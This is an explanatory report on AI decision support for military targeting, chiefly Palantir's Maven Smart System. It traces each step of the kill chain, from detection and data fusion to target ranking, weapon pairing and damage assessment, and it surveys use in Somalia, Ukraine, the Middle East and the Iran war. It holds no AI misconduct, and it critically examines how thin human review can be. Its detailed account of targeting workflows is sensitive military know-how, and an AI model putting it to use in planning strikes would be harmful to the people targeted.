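# AI decision support in military targeting and intelligence fusion: reliability, human oversight and repeated field use

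## What is AI decision support for targeting, and how did Maven begin?

AI decision support for targeting is software that analyses intelligence, points out things an armed force might want to strike, and proposes ways to strike them. It is usually called a decision-support system because a person still makes the formal decision. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the software company Palantir built for the US Department of Defense. MSS brings together feeds for commanders and analysts, including intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO has bought a version of MSS, and Ukraine and Israel have systems of their own.

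James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that over 100,000 people were using MSS, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Some of that use has little to do with targets. Terrill notes, for example, that the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application.

### The kill chain

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. There are six in US doctrine. Suppose a drone flies over a wooded valley where a truck carrying a missile launcher is parked partly under trees.

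1. Find. A detector, meaning a computer-vision model that marks and labels objects in images or video, draws a box round the truck and labels it a launcher. People decided earlier where the drone should fly and how confident the model must be before it shows a box. Nobody has yet decided anything about this truck.
2. Fix. An analyst checks the box and establishes the truck's exact position. The analyst decides whether the label is right, which is harder than it sounds: from above, a launcher can look much like a fuel tanker, and armies build decoys for exactly this purpose.
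3. Track. An officer in charge of the sensors decides whether to keep the drone on the truck, at the cost of whatever else it could be watching.
4. Target. Someone nominates the truck. A nomination is a proposal, from a person or a machine, to treat something as a target. Staff officers check it against lists of protected sites, estimate the danger to civilians and may consult a lawyer, while software ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach. A commander with the authority to do so then approves or refuses the strike.
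5. Engage. A pilot or missile crew carries out the order. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the truck can sometimes still call it off. A crew firing from 200 kilometres away mostly can't.
6. Assess. Analysts study new footage and produce a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the strike hit and with what effect. The commander decides whether to strike again.

Real operations are less orderly than this. Staff can work through the first four steps weeks ahead for a bunker, but they have to rush for a launcher that may drive off in ten minutes. Whatever the pace, by the time the commander considers the truck, a model, an analyst and a targeting staff may all have called it a launcher. The commander's decision is formally the most important in the chain, but it depends a good deal on the label from the first step.

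Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different sensors and sources into one account of what is where. In the valley, fusion might combine the drone video with an intercepted radio call from a missile unit and a radar image from the night before, so that the analyst sees one launcher on the map with three reports behind it. Analysts used to do this by hand. Project Maven's founding director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, has said that they spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. These figures look more like a rough impression than a measurement. They appear in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

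MSS lets a user work through most of the chain on one screen. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and then watches its effects through the sensor feeds.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone switches it on. Neither MSS nor the project it grew out of fits that definition. When the project launched, Breaking Defense (2017) reported that its first job was sorting video and that it was not like SkyNet, the fictional AI that controls weapons launches.

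Decision support is defined by who formally makes the decision, however little thought goes into it, so the line between supporting a decision and making one can be hard to draw. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated MSS and described one stage as "left click, right click, left click". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports a former senior defence official's complaint that viewers immediately concluded, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war in the Middle East. The demonstration supports the official's point about the clicks, which turned something on the map into a detection and moved it into a workflow before anyone chose a weapon or acted on the target. But those later stages happen in the same system, and it would still count as decision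 support if a person approved a strike with a single click.

A system counts as decision support whether its human reviewer catches most of its errors or only a few, but the reviewer's catch rate affects how many errors get through. If a system nominates *N* objects, a share *e* of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) wrong nominations get through. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 nominations, a tenth of them wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through, one who catches 10% lets 90 through, and having no reviewer lets all 100 through. The results with the 10% reviewer are therefore close to those of an autonomous weapon with the same detector. This calculation ignores correct nominations that a reviewer rejects by mistake.

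The distinction still matters, because a system that can't fire without a person stops when people stop approving, and there is someone to question afterwards. The formula also treats review as a single filter, but an analyst, a targeting staff and a commander all reviewed the launcher. If each looks at different evidence, together they are more likely to catch a mistake than any one of them alone. That advantage is probably much smaller if they all look at the same box on the same screen.

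The former official quoted above (or another whom the same outlet describes in the same words) raised a related worry in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In the official's view, a command-and-control platform, through which commanders direct their forces, is fundamentally different from a platform for seeing the battlefield and sharing intelligence. The military could in theory start "doing targeting off of it", whereas before it had drawn up targets and handed them to people for review. That change would show up in how headquarters work rather than in any single feature.

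### "Human in the loop"

Officials usually answer such worries by saying that there is a human in the loop. The phrase means that the system can't complete an action until a person does something, such as approving it. (A person "on the loop", by contrast, watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it.)

This constraint is real but weak, partly because it doesn't specify which person or which decision. An analyst, a sensor manager, a targeting officer, a commander and a missile crew were all in the loop for the launcher, and the phrase would still be true even if only one of them had any real chance to say no.

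It also leaves open how long the person has. Harper reports that Stanley has credited MSS with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Without knowing how many people were reviewing targets and how many of the targets planners had vetted before the war, we can't work out the minutes spent on each one, so the rate could be compatible with careful review or with hardly any.

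A reviewer who checks the raw video, or a report from a source the model never used, can find mistakes that a coloured box and a label don't show. Reviewers may also be formally free to refuse a strike but feel pressure to approve it because their headquarters measures its performance by strikes per day.

CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. The measures it cites concern speed and staff numbers, so the claim about judgement is so far unsupported.

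### Three settings of field use

Field use here means use by operational units rather than by developers or test engineers. It covers combat, exercises such as the Scarlet Dragon series of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and live operations without strikes. An example of the last is US Transportation Command, which told DefenseScoop that MSS is one of the tools it uses to streamline decisions while supporting missions around the world.

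Exercises, live operations and combat differ in whether anyone learns if the system's labels were right. The organisers of an exercise place the trucks themselves, so they can check every label. In live operations, a wrong label may never be noticed if no one strikes the trucks or walks up to them. Combat strikes are followed by a damage assessment, but the side that made the strike produces it, often from aerial images. A statement that a system has had years of field use could refer to any mixture of these settings.

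### Project Maven

Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He argued that the Department of Defense had to do much more with AI, and much faster.

The immediate problem was that drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. An official Department of Defense account later that year put the backlog in the millions of hours. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), reporting on a speech by the project's head, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described adding 1,000 more analysts as neither realistic nor feasible. The imbalance has largely persisted. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.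 Stanley, who led the project for a time, also recalled in his demonstration that people staring at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things.

The first version of Maven had the modest task of using detectors to mark objects in drone footage for analysts to look at. The team started with 38 classes of object, chosen particularly for the fight against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense. It had six members at first, and its software was already in use against Islamic State by the end of 2017, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Most military purchases take years or decades to reach the battlefield.

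The team relied on private companies from the start. According to Air University, Shanahan presented the project to more than 300 people from industry and academia in October 2017. Google was an early partner, but its employees protested against working on military AI and the company withdrew in 2018. Palantir took its place shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

The platform, MSS, came out of this later work, and its name is easy to confuse with the programme's. Maven is the programme, which includes several lines of work, among them the detectors. Most users see the results through MSS, which displays detections from Maven's models alongside many other feeds. Palantir is the platform's lead integrator but did not make everything that appears on the screen. When a news story says that "Maven" got something right or wrong, the name could refer to a detector or the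 platform.

In 2022 the Biden administration also split responsibility for the programme within the Pentagon. According to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the text-based functions. The NGA's part became a programme of record called simply Maven in 2023, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quotes. This probably explains why DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) calls Project Maven "now-defunct" although its successor continues.

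Funding grew with the number of users. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, initially for five of its combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may order, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Actual spending can be much lower. DefenseScoop describes this as the MSS contract from the start, whereas CSIS says the MSS work was added only in autumn 2025. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access further.

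### The March 2026 memo

In a memo on 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make MSS itself a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Under the memo, oversight of MSS would pass from the NGA to the CDAO, and its contracts would move to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. Feinberg set almost two dozen tasks and let the Pentagon's research and engineering office move the deadlines if a task threatened to disrupt delivery to users.

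It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the transition on time. In August an official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests the matter wasn't settled. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR) Maven Smart System Status* (Prior, 2026), an October article for investors, states most plainly that the transition has happened, but it cites no document or official for the claim and may be repeating the news from March. Later that month, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) covered the platform's growth at length without mentioning the new status.

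Funding is a further obstacle. As of 3 September, Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). After the November elections, the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reported that the bill was still stuck and that the government was running on stopgap money until 11 December. The Pentagon can call MSS a programme of record without waiting for Congress, but the purpose of that label is steady funding, which depends on an appropriation. On this evidence, the change is under way, but it is too early to call it complete.

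Programme-of-record status matters for reliability because it should, as Feinberg wrote, "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and make clear who is responsible for the system's performance. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that MSS had lacked formal training because it wasn't a programme of record. She also thought it had spread so quickly because it had so little structure, and wondered whether the new status would stifle the innovation that had made it popular. The number of users doubled over roughly the same months that Feinberg had allowed for putting the structure in place.

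## How does a report from a sensor become a target recommendation?

The drone camera's data on the truck in the wooded valley goes through about ten steps in software like MSS before the commander makes a decision. People are involved at every step, and each step has its own typical fault.

| Step | Input | Output | What people do | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Video, radar images, radio intercepts, text reports | Data on one clock and one map grid | Engineers connect each feed | Wrong time or position |
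| Shared record | Converted data, older databases | One record per object, unit or place | Analysts create and update records | Stale record |
| Detection | An image | Boxes with labels and scores | Someone sets the minimum score | Wrong label, or no box |
| Matching | Boxes and other reports | Reports attached to one object | Analysts merge or separate them | Wrong match, or one source counted twice |
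| Map | Records and boxes | A display the whole staff shares | Staff look for protected sites nearby | Missing no-strike entry |
| Validation | A box and the image behind it | An accepted or rejected detection | An analyst decides | Accepting the label without studying the image |
| Ranking | Accepted detections, the commander's priorities | An ordered target list | Targeting officers nominate and reorder | A wrong label moves an object up the list |
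| Pairing | A target, the weapons within reach | Ranked options | An officer picks one | Outdated data on aircraft or ammunition |
| Order | An approved target and weapon | A message to a gun, launcher or aircraft | A commander approves, a crew fires | The scene changes after approval |
| Assessment | New images | A damage report | Analysts judge the effect | The first label carries over |

Much of the public evidence about these steps comes from Palantir. CSIS worked partly from unpublished Palantir documents, and Stanley gave his March demonstration at a Palantir event. The two most detailed accounts of soldiers using the system are older. A targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps wrote the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* in 2023. He had worked closely with Palantir and other suppliers, so he knew the system well but wasn't neutral. For *Building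 the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched an exercise in June 2023. Evidence for the newer functions, including most of what language models do, comes mainly from demonstrations and officials' statements.

### Feeds and records

The military built many of its sensors with their own data formats. Before MSS, analysts would "literally swivel-chair between multiple different computers" and paste what they found into slides, Radha Plumb, a former Pentagon AI chief, told Fortune (2025). Stanley has said that Maven's first detectors could pick out cars and people, but that a headquarters running on whiteboards, slides and email had no way to use the results, according to the online magazine Pirate Wires. The programme therefore rebuilt the workflow around the detectors.

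*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, September 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that MSS has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. (The Pentagon renamed Stanley's office, the CDAO, the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.) US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through MSS in 2024, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whom CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly.

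Combining these feeds requires placing every item on a common clock and coordinate system. For drone video, software calculates the truck's location from the drone's position, the angle of its camera and the height of the ground. At a distance of 5 kilometres, an error of one degree in the camera's bearing shifts the calculated location sideways by about 87 metres. Clock errors also matter, because a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 17 metres every second.

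The converted data then go into what Palantir calls an ontology, a shared data model that defines the kinds of things the system keeps records of (vehicles, units, buildings, aircraft), the facts it stores about each kind, and the links between them. The truck's record might contain its type, its last known position, the time of that sighting and the reports behind it. It might also link to the missile unit that probably owns the truck, and offer actions such as "nominate" or "reject". The layout of the ontology in MSS isn't public, so this example follows the general pattern of Palantir's products.

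A shared record spreads corrections to everyone who uses it, but it also spreads mistakes, and records go stale easily because nothing forces anyone to revisit them. On the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile strike killed at least 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing the New York Times on a preliminary Pentagon investigation, reports that the building had once been part of the military base next door and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. This could have happened without any detector error, because the building was where the record put it and only its use had changed.

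### How a detector learns to mark a launcher

Developers train a detector on images in which people have drawn a box round each vehicle and labelled it. The model produces its own boxes for the same images, and a formula called the loss measures how far these are from the human ones. Training software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. The developers then test the model on labelled images that they held back from training. They usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the human box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.

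Training these models takes a great deal of human labelling. Maven's team had labelled about 150,000 images by December 2017, and the training set now runs to millions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). In November 2025 the NGA awarded a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years. The quality of the labels matters as much as their number, because if labellers confuse launchers with fuel tankers in overhead images, the model will learn to make the same mistake.

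The detectors in the 18th Airborne Corps' account belong to Broad Area Surveillance–Targeting (BAS-T), a part of the NGA's Maven that searches satellite images covering hundreds of kilometres. Some images are ordinary photographs, and others come from synthetic-aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud but produces grainy pictures in which metal objects appear as clusters of bright points. A model trained on photographs is of little use on radar images, so developers need separate labelled examples of radar images.

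Each box comes with a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.87 for "launcher" is high, but it means an 87% chance that the truck is a launcher only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 87% of the boxes with such a score turn out to be right. Developers can check calibration on their test images, though the result may not hold in a different country or season. The score also reflects only what the image contains, so a good inflatable decoy should score high.

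Someone has to choose the minimum score at which a detection appears on the map. Lowering it shows more of the real launchers but also more false ones. An analyst who sees an empty valley can't tell from the map alone whether the detector found nothing there or scored a possible launcher at 0.48, just below a minimum of 0.5.

Detectors get worse when the images they meet in use differ from those in training, a problem known as distribution shift. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss an example from early 2022. The Maven models that US staff used on images of Ukraine weren't adapted to snow or to tanks, so the staff collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed a detector getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers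 to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. This is partly reassuring, but it depended on the operators noticing the drop.

### Which reports concern the same truck?

A person or software has to work out that a drone video, a radar image and a radio intercept all concern the same vehicle before the map can show them as evidence for one launcher.

It is unclear how much of this MSS does by itself. CSIS writes that the platform "fuses all available sources" into a single map, and according to the Field Artillery Association article, BAS-T's algorithms fuse data from several sensors. Neither explains how. "Fusing" could mean that the software attaches reports to objects, or just that it draws them on the same map and leaves the analyst to connect them. The second would be easier to build and would leave people more of the work and more chances to spot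 a mistake.

If the software does the matching, it probably uses a version of a standard technique from radar tracking. The technique divides the distance between two reported positions by their combined uncertainty, √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the typical errors of the two reports. As a rule of thumb, a result above about 3 means that the reports concern different objects.

Suppose the drone video is accurate to 20 metres and the radar image to 15, giving a combined uncertainty of 25 metres. If the two positions are 50 metres apart, the result is 2, so they could well be the same truck. If they are 200 metres apart, the result is 8 and they almost certainly aren't. The radio intercept is much less precise. If its typical error is 500 metres, a vehicle a kilometre from the estimated source still gets a result of 2. The call therefore matches a farm lorry on the next road as well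 as it matches the truck under the trees.

The time between reports makes matching them harder. The radar image is perhaps eight hours old, and a launcher averaging 30 kilometres an hour could have driven 240 kilometres in that time. Matching the image to the truck requires assuming that the launcher stayed put. Software can narrow the options by comparing size, type and direction of travel, and by looking for the set of matches that best fits all the reports, but in a crowded area several sets may fit about equally well.

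I think a wrong match is worse than a missing one because it creates false evidence. If a detector has labelled a fuel tanker as a launcher and the software then attaches a missile unit's radio call to it, the tanker will look better supported than many real launchers.

Counting one source twice has much the same effect. An analyst at another headquarters might watch the same drone video and write a text report about a launcher in the valley. If that report arrives twenty minutes later, through a different feed and in a different format, the truck seems to have four reports behind it, although two of them depend on a single camera. Extra reports should raise confidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. The usual safeguard is to link every report back to the original sensor, which is easy for a box in a video but much harder for text based on someone else's written report.

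### From the map to the target list

After a satellite passes over and a detector processes the image, the detection boxes appear in MSS for the whole staff in real time, according to the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting officer. The artillery's intelligence officer and the imagery analysts see the same detections. In Palantir's public demonstrations, yellow outlines mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, Tom's Hardware reports.

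The map shows a blue outline around a site only if someone has entered that site. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes how an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of places such as schools. If a clinic opened beside the valley road last month and nobody added it, the map shows bare ground there, and a reviewer who relies on the map has no sign that anything is missing.

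Next, an analyst accepts or rejects the box. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps did this routinely in 2023, and the developers used their answers to improve the models. But analysts can only judge boxes the detector has drawn. The feedback therefore omits any launcher the detector missed, unless someone searches the image by eye, which is the work the detector was meant to reduce.

After a detection is accepted, the corps' staff check it against three documents that the commander has approved in advance before any decision to attack. The High Payoff Target List names the kinds of target that matter most. Target Selection Standards set out how recent and how precise a report must be, and are the main protection against acting on an old sighting. The Attack Guidance Matrix sets out how and when to attack each kind of target.

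Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. In a June 2023 exercise named after that goal, the organisers put thousands of detections into a given area to strain the analysts. The corps' targeting cell had about 20 people. At 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have about 72 seconds for each object if all of them did nothing but review and only one person looked at each object.

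The remaining detections go to the Target Workbench, a part of MSS that ranks them by priority. A wrong label does extra damage here because it can change a target's rank. A fuel tanker would normally sit low on the list, but one that the detector has marked as a missile launcher goes near the top, where staff have the least time to think about it. Some targets need approval from a higher level, and the corps reported completing that review within two hours in a January 2023 exercise.

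### Pairing the target with a weapon

MSS also proposes how to attack. CSIS describes an algorithm that suggests and ranks aircraft or weapons for a given strike, which Palantir calls the AI Asset Tasking Recommender in its demonstrations. The public descriptions don't include a formula, but recommenders like this usually first drop the options that can't do the job, such as an aircraft without enough fuel, and then score the rest with weights that somebody chose beforehand.

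For the truck, the options might be a jet 12 minutes away and a rocket battery that can hit the valley in four minutes. If the truck could drive off in ten minutes, the rockets rank first. But the jet's pilot has a better chance of calling off the strike at the last moment, and a ranking based on time to strike ignores this unless someone has added it as a factor. CSIS notes that MSS shows the locations of civilian populations in the same interface, so the officer can consider them, but it's unclear from this whether the ranking does.

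The recommender also depends on accurate data about friendly forces. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September the war with Iran had shown a need for a clearer view of the Pentagon's munitions inventory. With poor data, the software could recommend a missile that a unit fired the day before. A human will usually catch this error, because the unit will reply that it no longer has the missile.

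### Approval, firing and assessment

Once the commander approves a target, the order can go out through the same system. In the January 2023 exercise, the corps sent targets from MSS to an artillery brigade's fire-direction computers in Nevada, and the brigade fired live rounds. The corps also passed a target through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. The artillery system, AFATDS, is much older than Maven, and an early Department of Defense description describes it receiving a missile target digitally from an intelligence source. The digital hand-off therefore isn't new, but MSS adds machine detection at the start and a single screen that links that detection to the strike.

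In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes based on conversations with Palantir in May, Rozouvan (2026) writes that parts of the process can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the rest of the chain from sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers on the ground approved and passed on targets by phone or tablet. A Palantir representative gave another example, in which a message over Link 16, a military data network, went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said that a human remains in the loop and that each military decides how much to automate, within legal limits.

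This is a supplier's account of what its product can do, and it doesn't show that US forces have used it this way in combat. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Probasco works, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as writing in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That is compatible with the supplier's account, since a direct link between systems keeps the human approval and removes the manual handling around it. Probasco found the manual process full of inefficiencies and openings for error, and someone copying coordinates between systems at speed will sometimes mistype one. But that person might also have questioned a doubtful target, such as a missile launcher reported outside a dairy. Automation removes both the copying errors and this chance to question the target, and I don't know of any public measurement of which mattered more.

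After the strike, MSS can store the battle damage assessment. If the target was a tanker mislabelled as a launcher, analysts who see "launcher" at the top of the record and a burnt-out truck in the new images may well write "launcher destroyed", which would appear to confirm the original label.

### What the language models add

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and do a different job from the detectors. Palantir connects them to MSS through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In a typical request, an officer would probably type a question in plain English, the software would retrieve the relevant records, and the model would write an answer from them. The model would be working from the text of the detections, not the drone video. Manson similarly reports that in the war with Iran, language models sped up the process but didn't find targets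 by computer vision.

According to CSIS's reading of the Palantir documents, Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who don't program build functions that use a language model. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process with little direct bearing on targets. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that MSS can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

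Palantir first showed how this might look in a 2023 demonstration of planned functions. An analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and moved parts of the plan forward from the same window. A company blog post from March 2026 describes an assistant drawing insights and recommendations from drone detections, which is closer to a working product but still the company's own example.

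Finding patterns over time may be the most useful of these functions. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, told Manson that a language model can identify patterns across thousands of detections. An officer could ask where launchers have stopped along the valley road in the past month. But if the detector regularly mistakes one kind of fuel tanker for a launcher, and those tankers make a delivery every Tuesday, the answer would describe a launcher unit with a strict weekly routine. The answer would summarize the records correctly, and the consistency of the detector's mistakes would make it persuasive.

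Sources disagree about how large a part the models play in choosing targets. Defense One concludes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that MSS used at the start of the war, was an add-on that made the system easier to operate and didn't directly recommend targets. It also quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "pick targets", though the quoted passage doesn't identify the tools. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as picking or recommending a target. If a model summarises 200 reports and puts one truck in the first paragraph, it affects what the officer looks at next, even though it hasn't nominated the truck as a target.

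During the war, the system's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day, the spokesperson told Breaking Defense. A token is a short piece of text, on average around three-quarters of an English word. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, but the Pentagon declined to give examples of what people were using the system for, so these figures don't show how it was used. An NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This claim is about speed, and no published measurement accompanies it.

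The AI model that the software uses can also change. After a contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military work, and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has since named models from OpenAI and xAI among those in Maven. Palantir says its software can work with any model. That makes a replacement easier to install, but two models can summarize the same records differently, so what staff learned about when to trust Claude's answers may not apply to its successors.

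## Where have the United States, NATO and Ukraine used these systems?

Maven's first operational users were US special operations forces in Somalia, who received its detectors in late 2017 and soon disconnected them. Katrina Manson's book on the programme is the fullest public source for its early years. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she said the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because a team member knew a commander in the country.

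The detectors processed each frame of video separately, so the box round a car flickered as the model detected the car in some frames and missed it in others. Analysts found this distracting and stopped using the software. The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

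During a later raid, a detector marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at this stage. An analyst watching the same video can tolerate that error rate because a false detection can be dismissed at a glance. Manson told Hendrix that the software stayed "extremely shonky for years after that".

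Much less is public about Iraq and Syria. Intelligence analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State received the software in early December 2017, but public accounts don't describe any particular mission or how the detectors contributed. During 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, although many intended users remained reluctant to use it, Kraus writes. Google's models stayed in use in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

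In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, US commanders used Maven to follow events on the ground. One display showed aircraft movements, supplies, threats and the positions of key personnel. The software mainly tracked friendly forces, and it is unclear whether it changed any decision. According to Kraus, US forces did not use Maven for the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul that month.

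### Ukraine from 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave Maven its first test against a large conventional army. The 18th Airborne Corps used it from Europe to find Russian equipment. By May 2022, after the early trouble with snow and tanks, the corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a euphemism meant to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia. These often contained an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Ukraine could hit these points more easily once it had HIMARS, a US launcher that fires guided rockets.

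These figures are for the points the Americans sent. We don't know how many of them Ukraine struck, how many had Russian equipment on them, or how many the corps would have found without Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the software "still wasn't good enough", but that its supporters could now argue inside the Pentagon that it was very helpful. She also said Maven analysed social media posts to judge whether people in parts of Ukraine were losing the will to fight, which helped the US decide where support was most needed.

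Ukraine's own system, Delta, began as a volunteer project and became the armed forces' shared battlefield map. MSS has mostly served large headquarters that plan strikes across a whole region, while Delta's users are more often drone crews and brigade staffs. They open it on laptops, tablets and phones, and may be trying to hit a vehicle a few kilometres away before it moves. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* treats the time from detection to strike as the main measure of success, and says that arranging artillery fire by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer.

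Vezha, the part of Delta that handles video, uses a detector called Avengers on more than 100,000 video streams a month. The ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time, but doesn't explain how the missed equipment was counted. Delta is the main source of a training set of 5 million labelled frames, which the ministry has opened to Ukrainian developers. As with MSS, officials say a person makes the final decision to strike.

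Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukrainian forces also use Maven and other Palantir products to combine data from thousands of sensors, intercept Russian attack drones and plan strikes deep inside Russia. Defence24 credits Maven with helping Ukraine hit most of the drones despite a shortage of air defences, but gives no figures separating Maven's contribution from that of the other products, the crews or the interceptors.

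### The Middle East and Venezuela

US Central Command tried Maven's detectors in exercises for about a year and moved them into live operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. On 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck Iranian-backed militias and Iranian forces in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack in Jordan that killed three American service members. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military used AI to identify targets it then hit.

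Bloomberg reported more than 85 air strikes, a figure that often appears in accounts of Maven. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Statement on U.S. Strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2024) lists more than 85 targets, which its aircraft hit with more than 125 munitions. According to the Pentagon, the targets were at seven facilities, an average of about a dozen at each. Their locations matter for judging what the detectors did, because picking out a rocket launcher inside a known militia base is easier than finding the base.

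Moore said Maven had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, several of which US forces destroyed that month. By her account, the software found potential targets but did not verify them or direct weapons at them, and a person checked every step that involved AI. She did not tell Bloomberg how many of the 85 targets Maven had found first or how many of its suggestions staff had rejected. Iraq's government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites, according to the monitoring group Airwars.

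Sources differ on which system US forces used when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Kraus writes that Maven reportedly supported the operation. CSIS, which dates the capture to February, mentions reports that the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system. Neither describes what the software did. A language model could have been summarising documents, so these accounts do not confirm that US forces used MSS for targeting in Venezuela.

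### The Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury, is by far the largest known use of Maven in combat. On 11 March the Centcom commander, Admiral Cooper, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI tools were cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not name the tools, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted. At a briefing in April he repeated that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

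Other officials have been more open. Stanley credits Maven by name, and Manson says she has separate reporting that the system was MSS. But when Newsmax covered Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment, so the article assumed that the software had played a central role.

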